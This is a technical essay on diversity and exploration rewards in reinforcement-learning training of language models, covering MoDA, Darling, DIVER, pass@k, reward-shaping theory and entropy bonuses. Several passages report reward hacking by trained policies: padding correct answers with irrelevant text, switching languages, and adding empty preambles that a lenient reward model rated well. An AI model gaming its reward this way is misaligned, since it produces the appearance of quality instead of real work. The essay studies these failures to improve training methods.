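A program can't check a metaphor about time against an answer key. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore uses a reward model and sets a separate threshold for each prompt. Its method, MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), first samples five responses from a frozen copy of the starting model and scores them. The threshold is

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − mean score)

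Suppose the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5. The threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, so four of the five original responses would pass. With this setting, the gate excludes only responses that are poor for the starting model. A higher α makes the gate stricter.

A response that passes the gate earns a diversity reward based on its embedding's distance from the nearest other response in the group. Two identical responses both earn nothing, so the policy can't raise its reward by dividing its answers between two clusters, as it could with average distance. MoDA gives this reward a weight of 100 and adds a quality reward that rises with the reward model's score but levels off at a maximum, μ. If μ is 1, an extra distance of 0.01 adds as much reward as going from a barely acceptable response to the best possible one, so the reward for responses that pass depends mainly on novelty.

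The model writes six responses to each prompt, each under a different instruction such as "You are role 1", so it learns to answer differently in each role. Users who want a single ordinary answer can leave the role out. The reward also penalizes responses over 512 tokens, language switching, and formatting faults such as mentioning the role.

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original model. On other open-ended prompts, the average embedding distance between responses rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, although the gain was only one point with the model's thinking mode on.

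The paper tests the gate by comparing it with simpler rewards. The table gives average accuracy on the general tests with and without the role instructions.

| Training reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
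| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
| MoDA, diversity weight 100 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

At the same weight of 100, accuracy with roles was 71.6% with the gate and 5.4% with a plain sum. This is strong evidence that the gate prevented a collapse, although the paper doesn't test the gate separately from the penalties. Ungated training reduced accuracy mainly when the model was given a role. Accuracy without roles was 61.6%, close to the original model's 62.9%, so a trainer who tested only without roles would have missed the drop.

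A plain sum with a weight of 1 did fairly well, so a gate isn't the only way to get a usable model. But the weight has to be right, and somewhere between 1 and 10 the model became useless in its roles. (MoDA's distance is lower here than in the main results, probably because the models in this comparison trained for two epochs instead of four.)

The gate did not preserve quality on every test. On NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers to open-ended questions, MoDA with thinking on raised the average distance from 0.258 to 0.800, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On a test of generating scientific hypotheses, quality fell from 4.03 to 3.80 with thinking off. One would expect such declines from a rule that heavily rewards answers for being different once they are merely acceptable.

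### Multiplying quality by diversity

A trainer can avoid a sharp threshold by multiplying the quality and novelty scores. Suppose one response is poor but unusual, and another is good but common.

| Response | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor but unusual | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| Good but common | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.20 |

Only the product ranks the better response higher, but this result depends on the numbers. With a diversity weight below about 0.92, the sum would also rank the two correctly. If the poor response had a quality of 0.3, its product would be 0.27, and it would rank above the better response. A product fully protects only against responses with a quality of zero, such as wrong answers to a mathematics problem.

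Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe a method called Darling that multiplies a response's quality score by its diversity score. They train a classifier to judge whether two responses mean the same thing. A response's diversity score is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. If two of four programming jokes rely on the same pun about bugs, and the other two differ from those and from each other, the first two each score 2/3 for diversity and the other two each score 1.

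Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with either Darling or plain GRPO on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using a reward model for quality. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions judged by GPT-4o, was 55.2% with Darling and 48.7% with GRPO. GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench from 5.28 to 2.08, whereas Darling raised it slightly to 5.49. Darling also improved both quality and diversity in a model with 70 billion parameters, so the evidence for this method extends beyond small models.

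On mathematics problems, Darling's average pass@1 was 3.5 points higher than GRPO's with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.9 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter one. The gains in pass@128 were larger, at 7.6 and 10.2 points respectively.

Multiplying the two scores rather than adding them probably explains little of the gain over GRPO. When Li and colleagues standardised the scores and added them, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 53.2%, still well above GRPO's. Compared with the product, the sum did slightly better on both parts of another test, ArenaHard, and slightly worse on distinct answers. Li and colleagues prefer the product mainly because it needs no weight and no adjustment for the scores' different scales.

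Darling's rule can discourage correct answers that use a common method, a side effect that DIVER's rule lacks. Suppose that, of eight answers to a mathematics problem, six are correct and use the same method, one is correct and uses another, and one is wrong. If the classifier finds the wrong answer different from all the rest, each common solution has a diversity of 2/7 and earns 0.29, while the unusual solution earns 1 and the wrong answer 0. The mean is 0.34, so the six common solutions have a slightly negative advantage and training discourages them. Under DIVER's rule they would all earn at least 1, against a mean of about 0.9, and training would reinforce them. Darling's higher pass@1 suggests that this side effect rarely does serious harm, but it is still a reason to watch accuracy on problems that the policy already solves well.

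Multiplying ratings by diversity also causes a problem when the ratings are negative, because it favours bad answers that resemble the others. A response rated −2 scores −2 if its diversity is 1, but −0.5 if its diversity is 0.25. Before multiplying, a trainer should shift the ratings so that a worthless answer scores zero.

### Text that a correct answer can hide

The padded answers that Chen and colleagues found under DQO show that irrelevant text can earn a bonus even when the final answer has to be correct. Li and colleagues observed the same problem when they replaced the classifier in their method, Darling, with a count of unique 4-grams. Wrong answers still earned nothing, because the count was multiplied by a correctness score of 0. But the policy often raised its reward by switching to another language or adding comments on the problem's difficulty. Average pass@1 was 22.5% with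 the 4-gram count, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO and 26.9% for Darling with its classifier.

DIVER's textual measure also counts shared n-grams, and Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen models on mathematics, but their accuracy rose. One difference is how much diversity affects the reward. In DIVER, it can change the reward for a correct answer by at most 0.065, compared with almost 1 in the 4-gram experiment, and its weight falls over time. Darling's own success shows that a large diversity reward can also work if the measure is harder to exploit. Its mathematics classifier learned to distinguish solution strategies, so a change of language should add much less reward.

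The same considerations apply to the padding under DQO. In a group of four, DQO's bonus can differ by 0.41 between two responses even at a weight of 1. Chen and colleagues also used school word problems, most of which a model soon solves. In many groups, all the answers are then right and their rewards differ only because of diversity. DIVER's training problems were harder, so correctness probably determined more of its updates.

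DIVER's measures are also vulnerable to DQO's problem, because an appended exercise adds its own formulas. If a response has ten formulas and four are unique, adding eight invented ones raises its equational diversity from 0.40 to 0.67, just above the cap. The reward rises from 1.04 to 1.065. This increase is small compared with the reward for a correct answer, but it could still matter in a group where every answer is correct.

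The two teams also looked for different things. Chen and colleagues give examples of padded responses, while Hu and colleagues rely on accuracy, response length and rankings by a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The judge ranked DIVER's responses first in 76.4% of cases, more than twice as often as those of any other method. Its criteria included relevance and efficiency, so frequent digressions should have lowered DIVER's rankings. This is reasonable evidence that padding was not widespread in DIVER's responses, but it doesn't show which feature of the method prevented it.

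A trainer who wants to exclude text appended after the answer from the diversity measure should cut the response at the answer, not at a fixed length. When Hu and colleagues measured diversity in only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens of responses that typically ran to 1,600 or more, performance fell as the portion got shorter.

### Problems with no correct answer

If only correct answers can earn the novelty bonus, the model gets no bonus on problems where every response is wrong, which is where a new approach would be most valuable.

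Exploration on other problems may help indirectly. During training, DIVER had a lower share of problems with no correct response than the methods it was compared with, presumably because the policy carried over habits from problems on which it could earn the bonus. That can work only if the policy already solves some problems and similar habits help on the harder ones.

Directly rewarding novelty in wrong answers has produced conflicting results. It severely reduced accuracy in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, whereas Gao and colleagues got slightly better accuracy on Countdown when they restricted their bonus to wrong answers. The tasks may explain the difference. A Countdown solution is a short calculation with a few given numbers, so it leaves much less room for padding than a long mathematical argument. Gao and colleagues also measured novelty with random network distillation, which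 doesn't automatically reward length as an n-gram measure can. These results suggest that rewarding novelty in wrong answers is safest when the format restricts what a wrong answer can contain.

Partial credit is another way to learn from failures. In the puzzle experiments of *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, an unfinished board earns the cube of the fraction completed correctly, with extra weight on the squares the model had to change. A board that is half right by this measure earns 0.125, and one that is 90% right earns 0.73. The policy can then improve on puzzles it has never solved, but only by getting closer to the solution. Few tasks have such an easy measure of progress, though. For example, a half-finished proof may be close to success or completely misguided.

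MoDA's adaptive threshold is unsuitable for tasks with simple correctness scores because it would stop filtering out wrong answers on the hardest problems. If the starting model gets all five attempts wrong and each scores 0, the lowest, highest and mean scores are all 0, and so is the threshold. Every wrong answer then passes the gate. The formula suits open-ended tasks, where the starting model's responses are usually worth something.

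### Learned judges and unusual text

A reward model learns from examples of good and bad responses, and its ratings are likely to be least reliable for text unlike those examples. An exploration bonus encourages the policy to write such text. If a reward model also decides which responses pass the gate, the policy may find responses that are both very different from the others and mistakenly rated as good. The gate would block most nonsense, but training would reinforce any that got through.

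MoDA uses penalties as well as a reward model. Without the penalty for mixing languages, quality fell in some runs. The problem was severe for GLM-4-9B, and the paper raised the penalty's weight for that model from 0.1 to either 10 or 100 (it gives both figures). The same model learned to begin its answers with pointless preambles such as "As a model...". *Forty Shades of Blue* attributes this to the reward model, which tends to favour long responses and did not penalise the additions. Removing the preambles raised the quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the original model's 4.14.

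Here novelty can serve as a warning sign. Suppose a system writes several responses and uses a reward model to choose the best one, a procedure known as best-of-N sampling. It could subtract a penalty for unfamiliar text:

adjusted score = rating − weight × novelty

If an ordinary response is rated 7 and a very strange one is rated 8, a modest penalty for strangeness is enough to rank the ordinary one higher. Some brilliant responses will lose out because of the penalty, but that may be acceptable if high ratings for strange text are often mistakes.

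This is the opposite of an exploration bonus, although both can use the same measure of novelty. The choice between them depends on how much the trainer can trust the quality check. A novel response that passes an exact checker is known to have the right answer, but when a learned judge rates a response highly, the response's novelty is a reason to doubt the rating. A trainer who uses a learned judge and still wants to reward novelty could first require unusual responses to pass a second, independent judge.

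### Rewarding the success of several attempts

Pass@k training, which doesn't measure novelty, rewards the policy when at least one of k attempts succeeds. Variety therefore increases the reward only if it makes a correct answer more likely.

Suppose a policy always uses method A, which solves half the problems in a set. If it switched half the time to method B, which solves the other half, its pass@2 would rise from 50% to 75%. If it switched half the time to nonsense instead, its pass@2 would fall to 37.5%. If it only padded its correct answers, its pass@2 would stay at 50%.

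One way to turn this into a training signal is to form every pair of responses within a group and give each pair a reward of 1 if it contains a correct answer, and 0 otherwise. Each response then gets the average reward of its pairs. In a group of four with one right answer, the right answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets 1/3. With two right answers, each wrong one gets 2/3. With three, every pair contains a right answer, so all four responses get 1 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

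Pass@k training therefore concentrates on hard problems. If a problem's success rate rises from 10% to 11%, pass@4 rises by 2.9 percentage points. If it rises from 90% to 91%, pass@4 rises by less than 0.01 points. The policy thus gains little reward by giving up its remaining variety to become perfectly reliable. This is useful for exploration but less useful if users will see only one answer. If every response in a group is wrong, all the pairs fail, so this method, like a gate, can't favor one response over another.

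In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, pass@k training raised average accuracy in mathematics only slightly over GRPO, from 40.7% to 41.5%, and lowered pass@32 from 67.6% to 65.7%. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model trained with pass@k solved 80.0%, the same as the untrained model, while GRPO solved 76.7% and DIVER 86.7%. Pass@k training also produced the least varied responses of the four methods. Hu and colleagues ran it to compare with their own method, so these figures may not show it at its best. They suggest that rewarding group success does not guarantee more variety, or even a higher pass@k at every k.

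For tasks with graded scores, the equivalent is max@k training, which rewards the highest score among k attempts. If three responses score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the best scores in the three possible pairs are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.77. A policy can raise this average with a few excellent responses even if the rest are mediocre.

Max@k training, which optimises the highest rating among k responses, is risky with a learned judge because an occasional mistaken rating can count for more than consistent quality. Suppose a sensible response always gets a rating of 5, while nonsense gets 9 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Nonsense averages 2.25, so training on the average rating would favour the sensible response. But the best of four nonsense responses has an expected rating of about 6.2, so max@4 training would favour nonsense.

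## Whether reward-shaping theory protects the original goal

Pass@k training protects the task by leaving novelty out of the reward. Another approach keeps a novelty bonus but gives it a form that, in theory, can't change which policy is best. Hu and colleagues claim that DIVER's bonus has this property, based on a theorem from 1999. The theorem is sound, but it has a condition that DIVER's bonus doesn't meet.

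### The theorem and its proof

Reward shaping means adding rewards along the way to help a program learn a task whose own reward is rare. It can easily backfire. Grześ (2017) recounts in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that early users found a program could profit by repeatedly entering and leaving a promising area if it gained a reward for entering and lost nothing by leaving.

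Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of reward shaping to the form of the added reward, and proved that one form is safe. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the program moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

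where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the program gains a reward when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls back, so a round trip earns nothing. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless the trainer knows more about the task.

For a task that ends after N steps, the proof consists of adding up the extra rewards:

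[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potentials are 2, 5, 9 and 4, and γ is 1, the extra rewards are +3, +4 and −5. They add up to 2, the last potential minus the first.

The program can't affect Φ(s₀), because it hasn't acted yet. But its actions determine where it finishes, so γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which actions are best. In a task that never ends, this term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the trainer has to remove the term by setting the final potential to zero.

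Grześ shows that nonzero potentials in final states can change which action is best. Suppose a program can finish in either of two states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0, moving to the first gives 100 + 10γ in total and moving to the second gives 1,000γ, so a program that maximizes reward will choose the second whenever γ is above about 0.1. If both final potentials are zero, the two moves give 100 and 0 again. Leaving out the extra reward on the last step is not enough, because the same difference in potential could arise one step earlier.

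In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that the condition also covers episodes that the trainer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. For a language model, that includes responses that reach the length limit. When the condition holds, shaping shifts the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies as well as the best one.

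### Applying the theorem to text

In text generation, s₀ is the prompt and s_N is the finished response. If the final potential is zero, shaping adds −Φ(prompt) to the reward of every response to that prompt, and GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean. Suppose the prompt's potential is 0.3 and four responses have task rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Shaping changes the rewards to 0.7, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.3, but the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1.

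A bonus that satisfies the theorem therefore has no effect in GRPO if each response gets a single total reward. If the final potential is instead the diversity of the finished response, and the prompt's potential is zero, the bonus sums to γᴺ times that diversity. This is an ordinary diversity bonus. Because it differs between responses, it can affect training, but it can also change which answer is best.

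### DIVER's claim

Hu and colleagues define the potential as the diversity of the text so far. They add up the differences and correctly find that the total is the discounted diversity of the finished response. Without the cap and the gate, the reward is

r + λ × γᵀ × d

where r is the task reward, T is the number of tokens and d is the diversity of the finished response. Their theorem says that for any constant λ, this reward has exactly the same optimal policies as r alone.

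A counterexample with a diversity weight of 2 and γ = 1 shows that this is false. A correct answer with a diversity of 0.2 earns 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, but a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.9 earns more, 0 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

DIVER's actual weight is 0.1, at which a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one, but the theorem's guarantee still fails. Two correct answers with diversities of 0.2 and 0.6 get the same task reward, but with the bonus they get 1.02 and 1.06, so a policy that always gives the first answer is no longer optimal. The bonus is meant to favour some correct answers over others, but this also lets a model raise its reward by padding.

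The proof assigns the wrong value to a finished response. A state's value is the reward that the best policy can still expect from there. The proof subtracts λ times the diversity d from every value and shows that the equations for optimal values still hold. But a finished response has no further reward to expect, so its value must be zero. The proof gives it a value of −λd, as if the diversity bonus were subtracted after the response ended. Training never makes that subtraction, and if it did, the total bonus would be zero for every response.

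The cap and the gate move DIVER further from the theorem's conditions. When either one changes a response's bonus, the bonus no longer equals the sum of the original differences in diversity. A trainer could define a new potential that includes the cap and the gate, but its final value would still not be zero.

The gate keeps wrong answers from being the best response, but it doesn't preserve the ranking of whole policies. A policy that is right 95% of the time and always earns DIVER's maximum bonus has an average reward of 0.95 × 1.065 = 1.012, compared with 1 for a policy that is always right but earns no bonus. A policy that was both varied and always right would score higher than either, but a small model may not manage both. At this weight, the model could give up as much as six percentage points of accuracy for the full bonus and still score higher than if it were always right without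 a bonus.

### A correct proof for a different reward

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, do include the missing condition. They train models on questions whose answers depend on perspective, such as survey questions that people in different countries answer differently. Their reward is

δ × accuracy + (1 − δ) × diversity

where δ is between 0 and 1. In their proof, the diversity reward is a difference in potential, and the final potential is zero. The diversity term then adds −(1 − δ)Φ(s₀) to every response, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

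However, the paper's next derivation requires the diversity reward to vary. According to this derivation, diversity helps GRPO when all the responses in a group are equally accurate, because it makes their total rewards differ, which a constant reward can't do. The paper's actual reward scores the finished text on features such as the proportion of different words and the variation in sentence length. This reward differs between responses, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

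Wang and colleagues' results also show that the diversity reward was not a constant. They compared training with and without it on six tests, using models of seven and eight billion parameters among others. With the reward, measured diversity was higher for both of these models on every test. Accuracy was higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, but the smaller model lost 2.7 points on ethical dilemmas and 2.5 on commonsense questions. The diversity reward may well be useful, but the theorem can't rule out losses like these.

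### Credit for individual steps

Proper shaping can still help a program learn, because it changes when the reward arrives. Suppose the potential of a partial solution is its estimated chance of ending in a correct answer, which starts at 0.5. With γ = 1, a good step that raises the chance to 0.9 earns +0.4 immediately. If the answer is then correct, the last step earns the task reward of 1 minus the remaining potential of 0.9, or +0.1, for a total of 0.5.

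A mistake that lowers the chance to 0.1 immediately receives a reward of −0.4. If the answer is then wrong, the last step adds another −0.1, for a total of −0.5. The two totals differ by 1, as they would without shaping, but most of the difference now comes at the step that caused it.

A training method with a critic can use this timing. GRPO in its usual form can't, because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. DIVER doesn't require calculating the diversity of partial responses, which Hu and colleagues consider a strength. But skipping that calculation also means giving up step-by-step credit, which is the main practical reason to use a potential.

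Even an ideal potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko trained a program to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using each square's true optimal value as its potential, so every optimal move earned zero and every other move earned less. The program kept an estimate of how good each move was, and its progress depended heavily on the initial estimates. If the estimates start too high, the program has to try every move, and if they start too low, it can get stuck on the first poor move it tries. The optimal route was the same whatever the initial estimates, but when they all started at −1 or at 1, the program had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. It learned quickly when they started at 0, though its performance took much longer to stabilise, and starting at 0.01 solved that problem.

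### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, apply the theorem to exploration bonuses. In their method, PBIM, the program receives its bonus as usual at every step except the last, when it has to repay everything. If the bonuses are F₀ to F_N₋₂, the last step's reward changes by

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_N₋₂/γ)

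When a bonus is subtracted later, dividing it by a power of γ offsets the discount for the delay. The method leaves the optimal policies unchanged if every episode ends and no bonus depends on the program's later actions.

A bonus that is always subtracted later can still encourage exploration, because the program needs time to learn that the bonus adds nothing overall. Forbes and colleagues deliberately delay the subtraction to make this harder to learn. They tested the method on a grid puzzle in which the program has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The program received the bonus for moving to positions it had rarely or never visited in the current episode.

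| Bonus | Training steps needed, small bonus | Moves per attempt afterwards | Training steps needed, large bonus | Moves per attempt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | did not learn | 635 |
| Ordinary | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

The two settings also use different discount factors, which is why the results without a bonus differ. Repayment helped a great deal with the large bonus, which often changed the best route, but slightly slowed learning with the small one. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easier settings a program may learn to ignore the bonus before it has solved the puzzle.

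Exploration bonuses are usually positive, so the deduction that later cancels them can be large enough to teach the program that whatever happens near the end of an episode is bad. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from each bonus. The results in the table also depend on this correction. Without it, the program failed to learn with the large bonus.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises the method so that the program can cancel each bonus at any later step, and proves that the general version covers every potential-based method.

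These experiments used simple games. The method would not carry over to GRPO with one reward per response, because the bonuses and the later deductions that offset them would add up to zero. It also would not help with a diversity bonus on finished responses, even with a critic, because the bonus and its deduction would fall on the same step. A bonus for each token's surprisal might work, because it depends only on the text so far and a critic's estimates could reflect it before it is deducted.

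### What training finds on the way

A guarantee about the optimum applies to the policy that a perfect search would find. Real training searches imperfectly and stops early, so a bonus can lead it to a poor policy without changing which policy is best.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found a clear case of this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a program rarely scores without an exploration bonus. They compared an ordinary bonus, based on random network distillation, with several methods that preserve the optimum. With PBIM, the program never scored, although they ran each version only once. PBIM failed because the amount it subtracts at the last step is too large. That amount is the discounted sum of the bonuses divided by γᴺ⁻¹, which is about 23,000 times the sum if γ is 0.99 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.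 Subtracting each bonus one step after it was given avoided such a large subtraction, but the program still scored significantly less than with the ordinary bonus.

Another method preserves the optimum by steadily lowering the bonus's weight to zero, so that only the task reward remains. A game-playing program trained this way did well at first, but its score fell as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. But in CDE, removing the bonus partway through training improved the results. The results probably differed because the language model was already solving many of its problems by then, while the game-playing program still needed the bonus to reach any reward.

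Forbes and colleagues got better results with a method that gives the bonus throughout. The method adjusts the bonus only when, by a critic's estimates, the bonus would change whether an action looks worthwhile for the task. The best version introduced the adjustment gradually, because the estimates are poor early in training, and it scored significantly higher than the ordinary bonus. The proof that this method preserves the optimum assumes accurate estimates. For a language model, that would require a critic that can reliably judge unfinished answers.

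Shaping can also work well without any guarantee. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping rewards for the key-and-door puzzle and revise them after short trial runs. The success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. The researchers do not claim that these rewards preserve the best policy, and they warn that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which policy earns the most reward.

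## Entropy bonuses and training that does not converge

Most of the bonuses so far reward a policy for something it wrote. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for how widely it spreads probability over the tokens it could write next, whichever one it then draws. The objective becomes

objective = task objective + β × total entropy

where β is the weight of the bonus and the total runs over every token position in a response.

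Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, traces entropy bonuses to 1991 and notes that they have worked well in robotics and games. Programs in those fields typically choose among hundreds of actions at most, while a language model chooses among 100,000 tokens or more.

A bonus on a response directly reinforces only the tokens that the policy sampled, but the gradient of an entropy bonus covers every token in the vocabulary, so it can also directly raise the probability of tokens that the policy has never sampled. Trainers usually keep the entropy bonus outside the advantage, so GRPO's normalisation can't amplify it. But the bonus applies to right and wrong answers alike. When every answer in a group is wrong, the task reward has no effect and only the entropy bonus acts on the policy.

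### What a little noise costs

A policy can raise its entropy usefully, by giving more probability to a sensible alternative, or uselessly, by giving a little probability to thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team that developed DIVER) found that on average fewer than five of these tokens have a probability above one in a million at any step. The rest make up the tail of the distribution.

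Suppose the policy is certain of the next token, so the entropy is 0, and then moves 1% of the probability to the tail in equal shares. The entropy rises to about 0.175 nats. Uncertainty about whether the policy will draw the usual token contributes 0.056, and uncertainty about which other token it might draw contributes 0.01 × ln 152,064, or 0.119. To gain as much entropy from a single sensible alternative, the policy would have to give that token about 4.2%, so it can earn the same bonus by moving less probability if it adds noise instead.

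The longer an answer is, the more likely the policy is to draw a stray token somewhere in it. If 1% of the probability at each step is in the tail, the chance that a 5,000-token answer contains no stray tokens is 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If 0.01% is in the tail, the chance is about 61%. A stray token can ruin the rest of an answer because the policy has to continue from what it has already written, though not every stray token does.

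The trade-off between bonus and task reward also depends on the length of the answer. A correct answer earns 1 however long it is, while the entropy adds up over all 5,000 tokens. The table assumes that an answer is wrong if it contains even one stray token and right otherwise.

| Probability in the tail | Entropy per token (nats) | Success rate | Bonus at weight 0.005 | Bonus at weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
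| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.0022 | 61% | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.7% | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 0.175 | almost 0 | 4.4 | 44 |

At a weight of 0.05, even the smallest amount of noise in the table raises the total, because 0.61 + 0.55 is more than 1. At a weight of 0.005, a little noise lowers the total, but a lot of noise raises it to 4.4. Training changes the policy gradually, so at this weight it would counteract small increases in noise. A run could look stable for a long time and then fail if something pushed the policy far enough towards noise.

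The policy has less task reward to lose on hard problems. If it solves a problem only 2% of the time, moving 0.01% of its probability to the tail lowers the task reward by less than 0.01 and adds an entropy bonus of 0.06, even at the lower weight. These weights are not thresholds for real runs, because GRPO rescales the task reward but not the entropy term.

### How strongly the bonus favours rare tokens

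Hu and colleagues trained a model with an entropy bonus at a weight of 0.05, and the policy drifted towards the uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely and the entropy is 11.9 nats. They blame the tail. Their argument starts from the gradient of the entropy, which shows how the entropy responds to a small change in the model's parameters:

∇H = −Σ ∇π(a) × (1 + log π(a))

The sum runs over all tokens a. The factor 1 + log π is 0.31 for a token with probability 0.5 and −17.4 for one with probability 10⁻⁸, so the entropy term gives rare tokens factors that are much larger in magnitude.

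There are also a great many rare tokens. At most 1,000 tokens can have a probability of 0.001 or more, because probabilities add up to 1. The other 151,064 or more each have a factor of at least 5.9 in size, and these factors add up to at least 890,000. In general, for a vocabulary of V tokens and a threshold δ, the sum is at least

(V − 1/δ) × |1 + log δ|

The bound says nothing if δ is below 1/V, or about 0.0000066, because 1/δ is then larger than the whole vocabulary.

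A large sum of factors does not by itself mean a strong push, because the formula multiplies each factor by the change in that token's probability. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this change is generally small for rare tokens, and they present the sum as a diagnostic. A language model calculates its probabilities with a softmax, a function that converts a raw score for each token, its logit, into a probability. The gradient of the entropy with respect to one token's logit is

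−π × (log π + H)

where π is that token's probability and H is the entropy. As π approaches zero, so does this gradient.

Suppose the policy gives 90% to one token and 10% to a sensible alternative. The bonus pushes the alternative's logit up with a strength of 0.198. If every other token has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, their combined push is only about 0.0003. The bonus therefore favours the sensible alternative at first, as the trainer wants. But once the two tokens are equally likely, the push on both is almost zero, and the policy can gain more entropy only by making the other tokens more likely.

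The entropy bonus pushes harder on the tail of unlikely tokens when the tail already has more probability. The table shows the total push for a policy that puts all its probability outside the tail on one token.

| Probability in the tail | Total push on the tail |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.00003 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 1.3 |

If training adjusted the logits directly, the tail's relative growth at each step would be roughly proportional to this push. A tail with 1% of the probability would grow about 6,000 times as fast, relative to its size, as one with a millionth. A large vocabulary therefore creates a feedback loop that adds noise to the policy very slowly at first and then faster, and only the loss of task reward can stop it. In a real network the tokens share parameters, so the tail may grow faster or slower than this.

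Hu and colleagues also tested the role of the tail directly. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with three versions of the objective and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024 over eight attempts. Accuracy was 57.9% without a bonus, 53.2% with the usual bonus, and 58.1% with a bonus calculated only over the more probable tokens. This supports their explanation, although leaving out the tail also makes the whole bonus weaker, and AIME is a small test. The restricted bonus recovered the lost accuracy but was only 0.2 points better than no bonus.

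### Small gains and unstable runs

Other experiments with the usual entropy bonus have also found little benefit. Shen trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on 7,500 problems and the other on 40,000. The table shows accuracy averaged over six mathematics tests. AEnt is Shen's modified version of the bonus.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0 | 61.6 |
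| GRPO with the usual entropy bonus | 45.2 | 62.5 |
| GRPO with AEnt | 46.8 | 64.4 |

In the first model's run with the usual bonus, entropy was steady for about 175 steps, then fluctuated wildly. Accuracy levelled off at around the same time. The bonus weight of 0.002 was suitable early in training but did not keep the policy stable later.

Shen also proves a limit on how far an entropy bonus can pull a policy away from the best one. Part of this limit is a bias of at most

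β × T × log V

where T is the maximum response length. (The bias is smaller if many responses are equally good.) With Shen's weight of 0.002, responses of 3,072 tokens and a vocabulary of about 152,000, this comes to 73. Since the task reward can't exceed 1, the limit reveals nothing about how much accuracy a real run would lose.

In a small simulation, Shen had a program choose among 100,000 actions, of which between one and fifteen were best. The entropy bonus helped when ten or fifteen actions were best, but not when five or fewer were. Language models are closer to the second case, because in most places in a mathematical argument only a few of the 152,000 possible tokens make sense.

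*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five attempts to control entropy in a Qwen3-4B search agent that answered questions by looking up passages in Wikipedia.

| Run | Method of control | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| v2 | Entropy bonus with a larger weight | Rose until the output was incoherent |
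| v3 | Entropy bonus with a smaller weight | Did not hold steady |
| v4 | Higher upper limit on token updates | Collapsed later than in v1 |
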